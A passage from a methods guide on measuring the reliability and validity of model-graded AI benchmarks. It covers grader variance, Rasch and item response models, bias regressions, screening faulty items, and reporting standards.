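Here, adding a second grader helps more than adding any number of items. Rerunning the same grader would not help with the interaction either. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to using models to rate language learners' responses, points out that such grader preferences stay the same from run to run. Agreement between runs therefore supports conclusions only about that particular grader and prompt.

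Anand estimated these components from about 350,000 verdicts on 14 models, each with three different prompts. With a single current grader and a generic 0-to-5 rubric, reliability could not exceed 0.80 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, no matter how many items the test had. The limit was 0.92 on items from Arena-Hard, another benchmark. Adding an outdated grader, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate lowered the MT-Bench limit to 0.60, so a reliability figure means little unless the evaluator names the graders.

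The rubric also affected reliability. Anand compared the generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include some reference answers. On the same prompts, switching to MT-Bench's instructions raised the share of variation due to the models and their prompts from 4.8% to 8.4%, and reduced the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. The comparison changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

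Asking graders which of two responses was better nearly eliminated the model-by-grader interaction. But the same models' responses won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. An evaluator who uses this method needs to run every comparison in both orders.

High reliability doesn't establish validity. If every grader prefers long answers, models that write at length will score higher with all of them, and this will appear in the analysis as a difference in quality. Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so using graders from only one company may hide some of the preferences they share. Detecting a preference that all the graders share requires expert verdicts or a second way of measuring the construct, as in the multitrait-multimethod design.

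### Model severity and partial credit

The variance calculation treats scores as evenly spaced amounts, but the step from 1 to 2 on a rubric may be easier than the step from 4 to 5. It also works best if every grader scores everything. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, avoids both requirements. In the form that Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend for graded scores, the chance that model $n$ receives score $k$ and not $k-1$ on item $i$ from grader $g$ is given by

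$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_g - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_n$ is the model's ability, $\delta_i$ the item's difficulty, $\alpha_g$ the grader's severity and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching score $k$. If the right-hand side is 1, the higher score is more likely, with a 73% chance against 27%. A grader who is one unit more severe reduces the chances to 50% each.

Correcting for grader leniency helps most when different graders have scored different models, since a model with lenient graders would otherwise have an unfair advantage. If every grader has scored every model on every item, the estimated abilities rank the models exactly as their total scores do, and the correction changes only the distances between models.

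The partial credit model, which Masters introduced in 1982, lets the steps differ between items:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_{ik}$$

This suits Olympiad problems, where the first point may be easy on one problem and very hard on another. To study how veterinary experts rated the harm of claims, Kartáč and colleagues used a version in which the steps differ between graders. Suppose graders score claims from 0 to 2, and a claim's harm, $\theta$, is 0. A grader with steps at −1 and 1 gives the middle score 58% of the time, and one with steps at −2 and 2 gives it 79% of the time. Both graders' scores average 1, but the second grader gives 0 and 2 less often.

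The experts' agreement on harm was rather low, at 0.467 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kartáč and colleagues concluded from the model that the experts were mostly using the rating scale differently from one another, not rating at random. The researchers could then adjust for each expert's habits when combining the ratings.

The basic Rasch model could not correct the results in the example of A and B, because it assumes that a grader is equally severe with every model. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic when graders are biased towards particular models. Katoch and colleagues propose adding a term for a grader's affinity for a model. From GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, they estimate that it favours models from its own family. Yet their correction mostly raises those models' estimated abilities, when removing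 favouritism should lower them. Their corrections for response length or position may explain this, but the estimate needs checking. They acknowledge that correcting for known biases doesn't establish that the resulting ability estimate measures the intended construct.

### Separate noise from systematic bias

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, put the evaluation of models and the evaluation of graders into one regression. Each score depends on an underlying quantity

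$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}}$$

and a set of cutpoints converts $\phi$ into a grade such as 7 out of 10. The grader term captures severity, and the last term captures how a particular grader treats a particular model. Evaluators can add terms for items or for the length of a response. The estimates come with uncertainty ranges, so an evaluator can tell whether the data are sufficient to establish a bias.

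The framework can also explain why graders disagree. In one of the paper's examples, agreement between people and model graders is below the level expected by chance. The regression shows that the people consistently give higher scores than the models. Once Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's average severity from the predictions, agreement is much higher. The graders had mostly judged the responses similarly but used different parts of the scale, which a simple agreement statistic can't show.

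All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but are not evidence of how real graders behave. Interpreting the results also requires outside information. For example, to help determine whether a model grader's preference for longer responses is a bias, evaluators could compare how length affects the grader's scores with how it affects scores from blinded experts.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test a grader's consistency before comparing it with people. They make small changes to the grading prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and fit a model in which a response of quality $\theta$ gets at least score $k$ under prompt version $p$ with probability

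$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta - b_{pk})}}$$

The threshold $b_{pk}$ is the quality a response needs for an even chance of that score, and $a_p$ measures how sharply the grader separates better responses from worse ones. Choi and colleagues chose this graded response model because the partial credit model assumes that $a_p$ is the same for every version of the prompt.

Choi and colleagues compare a grader's quality estimates with those from human ratings only after the grader passes two checks. At least 70% of the variation in estimated quality must reflect differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates. The spread of quality among responses with the same score must also vary by less than 10% across versions of the prompt.

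The second check would miss a typo that raised every score by one point, because the same responses would still be grouped together and the spread of their scores would not change. An evaluator should therefore also compare the average scores. A grader that rewarded only length could pass both checks, since a good grader must be consistent but consistency is little evidence of what a grader measures.

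### Screen the items

A score matrix can also help locate individual faulty items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption behind any average score, that all the items measure one ability. If they do, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass the others, and their results on each item should correlate positively with their total scores. An item with a low or negative correlation may have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a grading error, so experts should examine it first.

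Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Earlier reviewers had already found the invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original test and second on the revised one. A small share of invalid questions can change rankings this much when all the models score close to the maximum.

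Flagged items are not always faulty. A sound item can correlate negatively with the others if it measures a different ability or if strong models refuse to answer it. Deleting such items automatically would narrow the construct.

Screening also misses any flaw that affects all the items. Suppose 20% of the variation in each item's score comes from mathematical ability and the rest is unrelated noise. Any two items then correlate at 0.20. Now suppose a grader's preference for confident prose, which is unrelated to ability, replaces some of the noise and accounts for 10% of the variation in every item. The correlation rises to 0.30, so the items look better, although a third of what they share is style. Anand recommends keeping the items whose scores differ most between models, which has the same weakness and might even favour the items where a grader's bias is strongest.

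### What to publish

Other people can repeat most of these checks if the evaluator publishes the following:

- the raw responses, including repeated attempts, with the exact prompts and settings
- the result of every check or criterion for each response, and not only the total
- the full rubric and scoring rule, the grader's instructions and the exact versions of the rubric and grader
- the experts' verdicts, how the evaluator chose the sample, and the grader's error rates for each model
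- the scores under at least one rival rule, with uncertainty ranges for the differences between models

Current practice falls well short of this standard. Anand examined 227 papers that compare AI systems using model graders and found that 91.2% named the grader, but only 38.8% gave its exact version. Some measure of uncertainty was reported in 45.8%, and only 19.8% stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks that used many kinds of grader and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

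Publishing responses can reveal the questions of a private test, which developers could then train on. The evaluator can instead release the result of each check under anonymous item numbers, along with a small set of retired items and their responses. Readers can use the check results to apply another scoring rule or screen the items, but they can regrade only the released responses.

The rival rule should be the one a reasonable critic would prefer. For a benchmark with all-pass scoring, that might be a rule that scores the fraction of checks passed, or one that counts only serious failures. If two models swap ranks under the rival rule, the evaluator should report this next to the main ranking, where someone choosing between the models will see it.
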